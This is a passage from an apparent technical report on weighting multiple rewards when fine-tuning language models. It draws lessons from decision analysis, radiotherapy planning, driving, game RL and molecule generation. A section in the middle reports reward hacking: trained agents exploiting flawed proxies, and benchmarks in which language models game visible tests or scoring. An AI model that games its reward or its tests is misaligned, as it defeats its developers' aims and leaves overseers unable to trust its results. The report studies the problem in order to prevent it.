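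Rounding to whole percentages fixes this example, because A and D then tie on correctness and A wins on readability. It also lets an ordinary weighted sum reproduce the strict priority. On a scale from 0 to 1, two different rounded scores are at least 0.01 apart, while readability can differ by at most 1, so it is enough to give correctness more than 100 times the weight of readability. Vamplew and colleagues warned that a single number might fail to represent strict priority, which happens only when scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

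Even when correctness has strict priority, the shorter or simpler of two wrong answers ranks higher. A designer who thinks brevity has no value in a wrong answer can't express that with priorities or weights.

### When is it valid to add scores?

The standard tool in decision analysis is the additive value function:

$$v(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, v_i(x_i)$$

Here xᵢ is the level of attribute i, such as a reading grade. The curve vᵢ converts that level to a value from 0 (the worst level under consideration) to 1 (the best), and the weights λᵢ add up to 1. The formula is the weighted sum used in fine-tuning, with the curves written out separately.

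*On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) states when such a function exists, citing Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook among others. Technicalities aside, if there are three or more attributes, every subset of them must be preferentially independent of the rest. This means that preferences among levels of the attributes in a subset, including the trade-offs between them, don't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. For example, if a school would give up two points of correctness for five of readability in a tutor that writes long answers, it must accept the same trade in one that writes short answers.

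Brevity and correctness fail this test. Suppose the designer prefers a short answer to a long one if both are right, and doesn't care about length if both are wrong. An additive function would need

$$v_c(\text{right}) + v_b(\text{short}) > v_c(\text{right}) + v_b(\text{long})$$

$$v_c(\text{wrong}) + v_b(\text{short}) = v_c(\text{wrong}) + v_b(\text{long})$$

where the weights are already inside v_c and v_b. The first line requires short answers to have a higher value than long ones, and the second requires the two values to be equal. No choice of weights or curves can satisfy both.

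Keeney gives a second form for such cases, which multiplies as well as adds. For two attributes scored from 0 to 1 it works out to

$$u = k_1 u_1 + k_2 u_2 + (1 - k_1 - k_2)\, u_1 u_2$$

where k₁ is the value of an answer that is best on the first attribute and worst on the second, and k₂ is the value of the reverse. Let the first attribute be correctness and the second brevity. If a long correct answer is worth half as much as a short correct one, k₁ is 0.5, and if a short wrong answer is worth nothing, k₂ is 0. The formula then gives 1 for short and right, 0.5 for long and right, and 0 for anything wrong. Those values are exactly half of the totals under NVIDIA's conditioned length reward. (Keeney's theorem requires k₂ to be above 0, so this is a limiting case.) His conditions also cover uncertain outcomes, which suits reinforcement learning, because training maximises an average.

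Analysts don't need algebra to notice in a meeting that the value of one criterion depends on another. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), warns them to watch for people who answer a question about one criterion with "it depends on" another. If the teacher says the value of a short answer depends on whether it is right, the developer should make the reward for brevity conditional on correctness. Correlation between scores does not imply this dependence. Short sentences and easy words often occur together, but a teacher may still value each regardless of the other.

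Even when independence holds, the curves are easy to get wrong. UPO's reading-level reward scores grade 6.5 exactly halfway between grades 9 and 4. To test that, an analyst would ask the teacher to name a grade g such that she would give up as many correct answers to lower the reading level from 9 to g as from g to 4. People tend to answer the easier question of which grade feels halfway.

Smith and Dyer show that the easier question can produce a wrong ranking. In their example, a person values a life by multiplying its quality, from 0.2 to 1, by the square root of its length in years and by a term for consumption. Asked for the midpoint of quality, this person would naturally say 0.6, but the careful question about trade-offs gives 0.447. An analyst who relies on the natural answers ends up adding quality to the square root of length, when only the product, or the sum of their logarithms,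 ranks lives correctly. For example, if consumption is the same, the person prefers 12.5 years at a quality of 0.5 to 2 years in perfect health, by 1.77 to 1.41. With equal weights on quality and length, over a range of 0 to 50 years, the analyst's sum ranks the shorter life higher, by 0.60 to 0.44.

### A swing-weighting exercise

Analysts set weights by asking how much a particular improvement is worth, because the question of how important an objective is in general has no definite answer. Suppose a school is choosing among three trained tutors.

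| | Tutor 1 | Tutor 2 | Tutor 3 | Swing from worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90% | 80% | 70% | 70% to 90% |
| Answers children can follow | 40% | 80% | 60% | 40% to 80% |
| Unsafe answers per 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 |

The analyst asks the school to imagine a tutor at the worst level on every objective: 70% correct, 40% readable and 2 unsafe answers per 1,000. The analyst then asks which objective the school would move to its best level if it could move only one. Suppose the school chooses correctness, so that swing gets 100 points. The analyst next asks how much the swing in readability is worth by comparison, and the school says 60. It gives 40 points to one fewer unsafe answer per 1,000.

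Each tutor earns points in proportion to how much of each swing it achieves. Tutor 1 achieves only the correctness swing, in full, and scores 100. Tutor 2 gets 50 points for half of the correctness swing and 60 for all of the readability swing, for a total of 110. Tutor 3 gets 30 for readability and 40 for safety, for a total of 70. The school should choose Tutor 2, but the margin is small. If the school had valued the readability swing at less than 50 points, Tutor 1 would have won.

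The government guidance tells analysts to look for reversals like this before anyone relies on a ranking. In its four-criteria example, changing the weights from 25, 50, 10 and 15% to 20, 60, 10 and 10% moves the second option into first place.

A school can reasonably give safety the fewest points when, as here, the three tutors hardly differ in safety. The guidance makes the same point about buying a family car. Safety matters a great deal, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should have little weight in choosing among them. If the worst tutor had given 10 unsafe answers per 1,000, the swing would have been nine times as large, and the school should have given safety 360 points, assuming that each avoided unsafe answer is worth the same.

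In a reward function that uses raw percentages, each objective's weight is its points divided by the size of its swing. The weight per percentage point is 100/20 = 5 for correctness, 60/40 = 1.5 for readability and 40/0.1 = 400 for safety, whose swing of one answer in 1,000 is a tenth of a percentage point. Safety has the fewest points but needs a weight 80 times that of correctness. UPO's weight of 0.95 on safety looked large because nobody could see the range it multiplied.

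The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) distinguishes decision stakeholders from subject experts. Stakeholders' preferences set the weights, while experts advise on how well each option performs and shouldn't express preferences in that role. One person can hold both roles. The guide also calls for an independent reviewer.

### Two errors people make with weights

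Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, lists twelve mistakes. Experiments elsewhere have measured two errors that bear directly on reward weights.

People don't adjust an objective's weight enough when the range of its possible outcomes changes. In theory, a larger range should get a larger weight. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found that people adjusted too little under both methods of eliciting weights. The error was larger when people stated ratios between weights directly than when the researchers inferred the weights by regression.

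*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects results on an index where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. A table in the paper gives von Nitzsch and Weber's subjects an average of 0.34, though the text puts their typical adjustment at about half. The paper also reports results by method from *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995). The index was 0.12 when people were asked directly for importance, 0.62 with swing weighting, and 0.63 to 0.78 with explicit trade-offs. So swing weighting helps a lot but doesn't remove the error.

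Monat's worked example shows how much adjustment a decision can require. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each, then compares three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The cheapest car is the worst or joint worst on everything else. If the analyst rescales each attribute to run from 0 to 10 across these three cars and keeps the same weights, the cheapest car beats the most expensive by 7.0 to 3.0, although it saves only $200. With an adjustment of 0.62, it still wins by 5.07 to 4.94.

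He concludes that analysts should change the scale rather than the weights. The buyer names an excellent price and a terrible one from experience, say $12,000 and $20,000, and the three cars' prices score almost the same on that scale. In an experiment with 42 students and staff, nobody using this method ranked the cheapest car above the middle one, while 6 people using swing weights did. However, he chose cases where he expected swing weights to fail, and 41 of the 42 participants still picked the best car when using them. Also, someone who really wants to save $100 isn't making a mistake.

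GDPO normalises each of the tutor's rewards within a group, just as Monat's analyst rescales the prices, which is why a tiny difference in readability outranked a correct answer. A weighted sum of the raw rewards avoids this, as long as the developer chose the weights with the rewards' ranges in mind.

The other error comes from splitting an objective into parts. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the same three objectives, described by three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly higher weights to the objectives described in more detail. This happened with several methods of eliciting weights, but the effect was somewhat weaker when people judged whole options and the researchers inferred the weights from those judgments.

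Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, conjecture that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, argue that group averages tend toward equal weights anyway, so an average can't show that any individual has this bias.

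Splitting safety into the toxicity classifier's six categories invites this error. If the tutor's designer believes that correctness, readability and safety each deserve a third of the weight, but the form lists safety as six of its eight items, equal weights would give safety 75%. A designer who moved only halfway back to a third would still give it 54%. UPO avoids this by combining the six probabilities into one score before weighting. Rubrics are more prone to the error, because a physician who writes ten criteria about what an answer should include and one about whether it is true has already shifted the total toward coverage, whatever points she intended. Designers can prevent this by setting each objective's weight first and then dividing it among its parts.

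### Radiotherapy planning

In radiotherapy a planner chooses beam shapes and intensities that give a tumour a high dose and the organs around it as little as possible. The software divides the patient's scan into small blocks called voxels. *Personalized treatment planning with a model of radiation therapy outcomes*, on prostate cancer, writes the objective for each organ or tumour j as

$$f_j = \sum_i \left(d_i - d_j^{\text{obj}}\right)^2$$

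where dᵢ is the dose in voxel i and the other term is the dose the planner is aiming for. The software then minimises a weighted sum of these objectives.

The weights are as hard to interpret as those in fine-tuning. A tumour voxel that gets 66 gray (the unit of dose) instead of 70 adds 16 to its objective, while a voxel of healthy tissue that gets 30 instead of 10 adds 400. A large organ also has more voxels, so it counts for more at the same weight. Planners have traditionally worked by trial and error, looking at the dose map, changing a weight or a target dose and solving again. The prostate paper uses an evolutionary algorithm for this search, varying both the weights and the target doses. The paper defines separate criteria for the decision itself that are closer to the clinical goals, such as the estimated probability of controlling the tumour.

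*Initial evaluation of automated treatment planning software* describes a study in which Nelms and colleagues gave different institutions the same scan, with the tumour and organs already outlined, and the same scored list of goals. Plan quality still varied substantially. Neither the planning software nor the treatment delivery method readily explained the variation, and the researchers attributed it to "planning skills". Differences in values couldn't be the reason, since everyone had the same scoring rule.

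In *A study on inter‐planner plan quality variability*, Lee, Wieczorek and colleagues compared radiosurgery plans for single brain lesions made by a senior planner, a junior planner and a novice. When all three worked by hand, the senior planner beat the plans the clinic had used, the junior matched them and the novice did worse. With an automatic optimiser, all three matched or beat the clinical plans, took less time and produced results that differed less from one another. Experience still had a small effect, through the settings each planner gave the optimiser.

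Even with better software, planners still have to decide what a treatment plan should favor. In *Multi-institutional comparison of treatment planning using stereotactic ablative body radiotherapy*, four institutions planned treatment for liver cancer. One chose beam directions to spare as much healthy liver as possible, two worried less about low doses to the liver, and the fourth gave priority to avoiding the stomach and bowel. Cagni, Botti and colleagues (2021), in *Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment*, found that even members of the same department scored the same plans differently.

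Planners can now compute part of the Pareto front and then choose a plan from it. The planner moves a slider for each objective, and the software blends the stored plans to match. According to *Dosimetric comparison of VMAT standard optimization (SO) and multi‐criteria optimization (MCO)*, one common system needs at least 2n stored plans for n objectives, and the hospital in that study uses 4n.

*Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment plans* tested this with three people who had never planned this kind of treatment. For each head and neck patient, the software optimized every objective separately, then computed a balanced plan and further plans to fill in the Pareto front. The novices chose a plan with the sliders while colored markers showed which clinical limits it met. No oncologist took part in the final choice. As the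 title states, the novices produced high-quality plans efficiently, but they started from a template based on earlier conventional plans, so they relied partly on the expertise behind those plans.

Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017), in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, gave the sliders to the physicians instead. The pilot study compared the physicians' plans with the original plans for 12 brain tumour patients and 10 prostate patients whom the hospital had already treated. The person responsible for the trade-off then sees directly how much one objective worsens when another improves, and doesn't have to describe a preference to a planner.

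Choosing from a front still takes judgment. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* reports that this step varies appreciably with the physician's experience, and that the range of options can be especially demanding for physicians with little experience. A front's usefulness also depends on how well its objectives measure plan quality. In *A linear programming approach to inverse planning in Gamma Knife radiosurgery*, optimised plans dominated manual ones in almost 60% of cases. But the cost function measured two standard aspects of plan quality only indirectly, so a plan wasn't guaranteed to be Pareto optimal when those aspects were included.

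### What a language model developer can borrow

The swing question can be used for fine-tuning with almost no change. Before training, the developer can sample a few hundred responses from the starting model, find the worst and best levels of each reward, and ask the school how much it values moving from one to the other. Dividing each of these values by the reward's range gives its raw weight. The weights stay valid as the policy improves, as long as a point of each reward is still worth the same to the school.

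The independence check takes even less work. The developer asks the teacher whether she would still value a simpler answer if it were wrong, or a correct one if it were unsafe. Where she says the value of one quality depends on another, the developer makes the reward for the first conditional on the second. Reviewing in rounds also works if the developer trains the model briefly with two or three sets of weights and shows the teacher the answers. She can judge a page of answers far more easily than a weight ratio of 5 to 1.5.

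Fine-tuning differs from treatment planning in how long it takes to solve again with new weights. *A parallel algorithm for generating Pareto‐optimal radiosurgery treatment plans* (2026) produces 441 plans, one for every combination of 21 settings on each of two sliders, in under two minutes. UPO needs about a day on eight processors for one set of weights, so 441 sets would take more than a year on the same processors.

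Inspection is also much weaker for a tutor than for a treatment plan. A planner can check the calculated dose in every part of one patient before treatment, but a developer can read only a sample of what the tutor might say. If one answer in 1,000 is unsafe, someone who reads 300 answers has a 74% chance of seeing no unsafe ones.

Blending two treatment plans also differs from blending two policies. A plan halfway between two others gives each voxel roughly the average of their doses, so every organ gets a compromise between the two. A tutor that mixes two policies answers each child using one or the other, so it compromises only on average.

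## How does it compare with reward design in driving, games and molecular design?

A radiotherapy planner can check a plan before treating the patient. Researchers who train driving systems, game-playing programs or molecule generators work more like language model developers. They write a reward, let a program search for whatever scores highest, and then find out what the reward favours. Their mistakes are often easier to see than those in language models, since almost anyone can recognise a car crash.

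### Driving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 papers on teaching cars to drive by reinforcement learning. Of the ten papers they studied in detail, only one fully described its reward and training set-up, so they had to ask the teams behind the other nine for the missing details.

One check compares the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that stays parked. Knox and colleagues could estimate both totals for nine papers, and in seven of them the car that crashed scored higher.

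This mistake is easy to make because the reward and the penalty can each look reasonable by themselves. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km trip and loses 3 points for a crash. Crashing halfway earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, which is more than the 0 points for staying parked.

A penalty that passes this check can still be far too small. Another check works out how often a car could crash before the reward favored leaving it parked. If G is the total reward for a trip and p is the chance of arriving safely, the break-even point is where

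$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrive}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

In the example, with a penalty of C points (at least 5), this is one crash every C kilometres. With a penalty of 100, a car that crashed every 101 km would still score better than a parked one, even though the penalty is ten times what a whole trip earns.

Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car would have been acceptable even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, but the gap is so large that the estimate could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion that all nine rewards tolerated unsafe driving. One of the nine papers was about a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. All nine were also research projects, and a company that puts cars on public roads may set its rewards differently.

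A small penalty for crashing is practical early in training, because a car that is still learning crashes a lot and a large penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

### The same check on a language reward

Suppose the tutor earns 1 for a correct answer and 0.25 for a short one. Short answers then earn more on average whenever

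$$p_{\text{short}} + 0.25 > p_{\text{long}}$$

where each p is the chance that an answer of that length is correct. The reward therefore favors short answers until they cost more than 25 percentage points of accuracy. If the tutor's long answers are right 90% of the time, it would score higher by switching to short answers that are right 66% of the time. A school that would give up at most 2 points of accuracy for brevity should set the weight at 0.02.

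Giving a brevity bonus only for correct answers protects accuracy less than one might expect. A short answer then scores 1.25 × p_short on average, so if long answers are 90% accurate, short ones score higher as soon as they are more than 72% accurate, a loss of up to 18 points. On hard questions, where long answers are right 40% of the time, short answers can be up to 8 points less accurate and still score higher, compared with 25 points without the condition. The condition therefore protects accuracy most where accuracy is low.

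Saying "I don't know" is the language model's equivalent of staying parked. The usual reward gives it 0, the same as a wrong answer. To make the tutor answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right, the developer would have to deduct 9 points for a wrong answer. At 90%, answering would then earn an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as saying "I don't know".

These calculations show which trade-offs a reward allows, not necessarily which ones training produces. With NVIDIA's ordinary length reward at full weight, a model could have given up any amount of accuracy for brevity without lowering its total reward, yet accuracy on AIME fell by only about 5 points under GRPO. The calculations also apply only to a plain sum of rewards, not to GDPO.

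### Rewarding the method instead of the result

Thirteen of the 19 driving papers rewarded a way of driving as well as its results, for example staying near the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. Researchers use this technique, called reward shaping, because a car learns slowly if it finds out only at the end of a trip whether it did well. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The racing-game researchers reported that their car didn't take the best line, partly because they had rewarded it for staying near the centre of the track.

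The tutor's reading-level reward is shaping in this sense. The school wants children to understand, and short sentences are one way to help them do so. A trade between two real aims, such as correctness and understanding, can leave the school better off overall, but nobody gains if the tutor gives up correctness for shorter sentences that children understand no better.

Some shaping methods guarantee that the best policies stay the same with or without the extra reward. Knox and colleagues recommend these methods and also recommend defining the shaping reward separately from the true one. Of the papers they studied in detail, eight used shaping, and none of those explained this separation. For the tutor, separating the two would mean reporting how well children understood the answers separately from the reading-level score.

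Driving researchers also set weights by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process had done so, as had most of the practitioners whom Booth and colleagues surveyed. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the rewards can be added up without separate weights. Deaths already have an official figure, since the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020. It would be much harder to put a price on the effects of a language model's answer, such as confusing a ten-year-old.

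Even progress towards the destination, which looks easy to measure, is hard to reward well. A taxi that always stops halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but most passengers would prefer the second taxi. Two tutors with the same average scores can differ in the same way.

### Games and simulated control

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens when more capable programs optimise a flawed reward. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each program on a flawed reward and measured its performance with a separate "true" reward.

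They then made the networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a particular size.

The clearest example is a highway with an on-ramp, where the aim was a short average commute but the reward was for high average speed. Smaller neural networks let cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones kept the cars they controlled stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because most cars were already on the highway, but the cars on the ramp never finished their commutes.

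Pan and colleagues sorted their flawed rewards into three kinds, which gives some idea of which mistakes matter most:

| Mistake in the reward | Example | Cases | True reward fell with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right measures, wrong weights | too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong measure | average speed instead of commute time | 4 | 3 |
| Right idea, measured in too few places | speed recorded only near the merge | 1 | 1 |

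Wrong measures did harm more often than wrong weights. If that holds for language models, a developer who spends a week adjusting the weight on a reading-level formula might do better to improve the formula instead. But the evidence is only nine hand-picked cases, and one weighting error that had seemed harmless, in the Atari game, lowered the true reward when training went on longer.

The number of failures also depends on what the researchers called the true reward. In the insulin task, the larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, which the flawed reward measured. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the true reward was the patient's expected cost, and the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. A patient with good insurance might call it a success, since they would pay less of that cost themselves.

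Their most useful result for a language model developer is that training on a flawed reward can lower the true reward even when the two are positively correlated. They found this in three of the four settings where they measured the correlation. So a strong correlation between the tutor's reading-level score and what children understand wouldn't be enough to show that the score is safe to train on.

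Later tests of language models don't show a simple rise in reward hacking with capability. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' results on visible and hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some gap. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less hacking as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at a higher rate on ambiguous problems, but there were only nine of those. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) is closer to the 2022 result because it reports a model-size threshold for hacking in one coding environment.

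The amount of reinforcement learning may affect reward hacking more than model size does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, on the same tasks. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, which had much more reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. That survey warns against drawing conclusions about scale from comparisons like this one.

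The two sets of results can both be right, because the newer benchmarks mostly test finished models on new tasks, whereas Pan and colleagues trained every program on the flawed reward. A stronger model may be better both at understanding what the designer meant and at finding loopholes, and training on a flawed reward encourages it to use the loopholes.

### Molecular design

A useful drug has to act on its target, dissolve, stay in the body long enough and be possible to manufacture. Chemists often combine such requirements with desirability functions, a method that Harrington proposed in 1965, according to *Electropolishing Stainless Steel Optimization*. Derringer and Suich gave it a widely used form in 1980. NIST's *Multiple responses*, part of an engineering handbook, sets out the formulas. For a property Y that should be high, the score is

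$$d = \begin{cases} 0 & Y < L \\ \left(\dfrac{Y-L}{T-L}\right)^{s} & L \le Y \le T \\ 1 & Y > T \end{cases}$$

L is the lowest acceptable value, T is a value that is good enough, and s controls how the score rises between them. The overall score for k properties is their geometric mean:

$$D = (d_1 d_2 \cdots d_k)^{1/k}$$

Taking the root doesn't change the ranking, so the method orders candidates as a plain product would, and one unacceptable property makes the total 0.

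Another version handles properties that should be neither too high nor too low. The tutor could use it for reading level, with a target of grade 5 and limits at grades 2 and 9. "Plants make food by magic", at grade 0.5, would then earn 0 instead of full marks. The policy could still earn reward by writing slightly longer nonsense.

NIST's worked example optimises a tyre rubber recipe for four properties. The best recipe scores 0.34, 1.0, 0.49 and 0.76 on them, and 0.596 overall. These scores come from equations fitted to 20 experiments, and the equation for the property that scores 1.0 fits worst. NIST tells engineers to make the rubber and measure its properties before relying on the result.

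Molecule generators use the same method. One of the best known is REINVENT, which AstraZeneca uses in most of its drug discovery programmes, according to *Generative Active Learning for Molecular Design with REINVENT*. The user picks the properties and turns each into a score between 0 and 1. The program can combine the scores with a weighted geometric mean, in which each weight is an exponent.

These weights can be as misleading as those in a sum. In *SyntheMol-RL*, researchers looking for antibiotics gave REINVENT a predicted antibacterial score and three yes-or-no scores, for solubility, ease of synthesis and size. They tried weights of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 on antibacterial activity and found that 5 gave the most promising molecules. But when the other three scores can only be 1 or 0, the total for a molecule that passes all three is

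$$D = a^{\,w/(w+3)}$$

where a is the antibacterial score and w its weight. Whatever the weight, the molecule with the higher a wins. The weight changes only the size of the gap. A molecule with a = 0.5 scores 0.84 at a weight of 1 and 0.51 at a weight of 100, against 1 for a perfect molecule. So the weight changed how strongly the search favored better antibiotics, and had no effect on the priority of activity over solubility.

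Designers also decide, for each property, whether a failure should lower the score slightly or reduce it to zero. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Generating Covalent Inhibitor Candidates* (2026) gradually lowers the score for ease of synthesis past a hand-chosen threshold, so that the search can still pass through molecules that are slightly hard to make. But a molecule gets 0 for covalent activity if its predicted probability of forming the required bond is below 50%.

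### When generators exploit the score

Many of the scores come from models trained on small sets of laboratory results, and a generator can find molecules that these models wrongly score highly. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz and colleagues, 2019) drew attention to the problem. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) describes the 2019 experiment and disputes what it showed.

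Renz and colleagues took data on three proteins that drugs can target and split each dataset in half. They trained a classifier on the first half to predict whether a molecule would be active, and used its score as the reward for three kinds of generator. As controls, they trained another classifier on the same half with a different random seed, and a third on the second half. During the search, the rewarded classifier's score kept rising while the control scores levelled off much lower, and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of the rewarded classifier.

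Langevin and colleagues found that the classifiers disagreed even on ordinary molecules that none of them had seen. For one protein, the molecules that the first classifier scored highest, at 0.5 to 0.6, scored less than 0.2 on the classifier trained on the other half of the data. The gap would therefore have appeared even if the generators had not exploited the first classifier. The datasets had only 667 to 842 molecules each, of which 40 to 140 were active.

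When Langevin and colleagues set up two tasks in which the classifiers agreed beforehand, the gap mostly disappeared. They also started the search from molecules similar to the training data, which may explain part of the improvement. The generators still produced chemically implausible molecules, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds, so classifiers trained on similar data can agree with one another and still miss flaws that a chemist would notice immediately.

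A language model developer can easily run the same test before training. She can fit two readability models on separate halves of the labelled answers and compare their scores on new answers. If the models disagree about the answers that score highest, training will fit the policy to the peculiarities of whichever model she uses. Even if they agree, she still needs a teacher to read the results.

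Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, tried a different defence. They wanted molecules that are metabolically stable, pass through membranes and block EGFR, a protein involved in cancer. A separate learned model predicted each property. The reward was a weighted geometric mean of the three scores if the molecule was similar enough to one in each model's training data, and 0 otherwise.

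Without that condition, the predicted properties improved but the molecules looked nothing like known EGFR drugs. With it, the predictions were still good, the molecules shared a core structure with existing drugs, and one generated molecule was itself an approved drug. This is encouraging, but resemblance to known drugs doesn't measure how well a new molecule works, and the method will miss good molecules that don't resemble them.

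The KL penalty in fine-tuning serves a similar purpose, but it measures distance from the starting model, whereas Yoshizawa and colleagues measure distance from the data used to train each scoring model. Distance from the training data may be more relevant for a tutor whose safety and readability models were trained on different texts.

A scoring rule can be exploited even if it isn't a trained classifier. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* warns that a generator can raise docking scores, which estimate how well a molecule fits its target protein, by adding long, floppy chains that touch more of the protein. These chains make the molecule harder to produce and worse as a drug.

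### Is it harder for language models?

Defining auxiliary rewards for language models is arguably no harder than defining objectives for driving, games or molecular design. The table compares these fields. Its entries are judgements, except for the measured times.

| Field | Can the aim be measured directly? | Is the measure a learned model? | Does the aim change from case to case? | Cost of trying new weights | Can the result be tested before use? |
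|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models: length and layout | yes | no | a little | a training run | on a sample of answers |
| Language models: readability, safety, helpfulness | only by asking or testing people | often | with almost every prompt | about a day on eight processors for UPO's 13B model | on a sample, and slow effects on people may not show |
| Driving | crashes and arrivals yes, comfort poorly | usually not | somewhat, with the place and the passengers | a training run | partly, but serious crashes are rare |
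| Games | yes, if the score is the aim | usually not | no | a training run | yes, by playing |
| Molecular design | only in a laboratory | often | between projects | another run of the generator | yes, a few molecules at a time |
| Radiotherapy | dose yes, effect on the patient no | usually not | with each patient | 441 plans in under two minutes in one system | dose yes, outcome no |

There are good reasons to think that rewards are easier to specify for language models than for driving or molecular design. Seven out of nine driving rewards ranked crashing above staying parked, even though a crash is an obvious failure. A word limit is easy to specify by comparison. Language model developers also start with a model that already writes decent answers, so they have less need for the reward shaping that driving researchers used to get learning started. They can write a criterion in ordinary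 English and have another model apply it. They can also read an answer in a minute, while a chemist has to wait for someone to make the molecule.

The best argument against the comparison is that the tutor's aim changes with the question. A drug project can keep one list of desired properties for a whole search. The tutor needs a reward that works for questions about photosynthesis or bleach and for those from a child who is afraid of the dark, and the value of brevity differs among them. Driving has a milder version of this problem, and Knox and colleagues think the ideal might be different rewards for different regions and groups of people. There is also often no outcome to check an answer against, as there is when a molecule either blocks a protein or doesn't. Two physicians can read the same answer and disagree about whether it meets a criterion.

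So the claim is right for rewards that a program can check, and probably wrong for qualities like readability and safety across open-ended questions. A plausible first version of those rewards is easier to write than one for a car, but harder to evaluate. Language models are clearly at a disadvantage compared with radiotherapy, but it is much less certain whether they are at a disadvantage compared with driving and molecular design.

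There is little evidence for ranking these fields by how hard their rewards are to write. The driving counts come from one review of research papers published by 2021, and the language model studies described so far include no similar count. A high failure rate in driving shows that driving rewards are hard to write, but not whether language rewards are harder. The fields also overlap. *C-MORAL* fine-tunes language models to design molecules, so it faces the difficulties of both. A fair test would have the same people write rewards for a simulated car and for a language model tutor, then judge both by outcomes the designers hadn't seen, such as the car's crashes and the test results of many ten-year-olds taught by the tutor.

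## Can the rewards and weights be learned, automated or chosen later?

The tutor's developer has to write each reward function, set the weights, and choose a trade-off before training starts. Researchers have tried to automate the writing, learn the weights from data, and postpone the trade-off until after training. All these proposals still need somebody to name the objectives and supply a measure, an example or a judgement that captures them. If that input is faulty, an automatic method will go wrong as easily as a person would. How much this matters depends on which part of the work was causing problems.

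### Having a language model write the reward

In *Eureka* (2023), a language model wrote reward functions as code, mainly for simulated robots. After each round of training, it received the results and rewrote the code. *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to several objectives in a system called ERFSL. In its simulated task, mobile machines had to collect data from scattered sources while avoiding collisions, staying inside a boundary, reaching each source before its data overflowed, and using little energy.

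The user describes the simulation and states each requirement as a number, such as zero collisions. GPT-4o writes separate reward code for each requirement, and the system tests each piece by itself. If a piece fails, another prompt, the reward critic, has GPT-4o list possible causes, check the simulation's code and the requirement, and write a corrected version. One correction per requirement was enough.

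Checking the pieces separately seems to have helped. When the researchers flipped a sign so that the code rewarded collisions, the critic found the error. When GPT-4o was given the whole reward function at once, in a prompt modelled on Eureka, it only changed the weights, even when told that the code contained errors. UPO's 2024 safety formula had a similar fault, since it gave nearly full marks to a toxic response. A critic like this could therefore be useful even to people who write their rewards by hand.

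GPT-4o next estimates how large each component's values usually are and picks five sets of weights that put the components on a similar scale. After a training run with each set, the logs are summarised in words using another prompt. GPT-4o then proposes five new sets by raising or lowering particular weights and combining changes from different sets. The table gives the average number of rounds, over five repetitions, before the machines met the requirements.

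| Starting weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Components balanced in advance | 0.4 | not reported |
| Components not balanced | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Energy weight 500 times too large | 5.2 | 8.6 |

GPT-4o's main contribution was to identify from the logs which weight was wrong and whether it was too high or too low. Needing only 5.2 rounds is less impressive. GPT-4o began with fivefold changes, and a rule that divided the energy weight by 5 each round would have undone a 500-fold error in four rounds.

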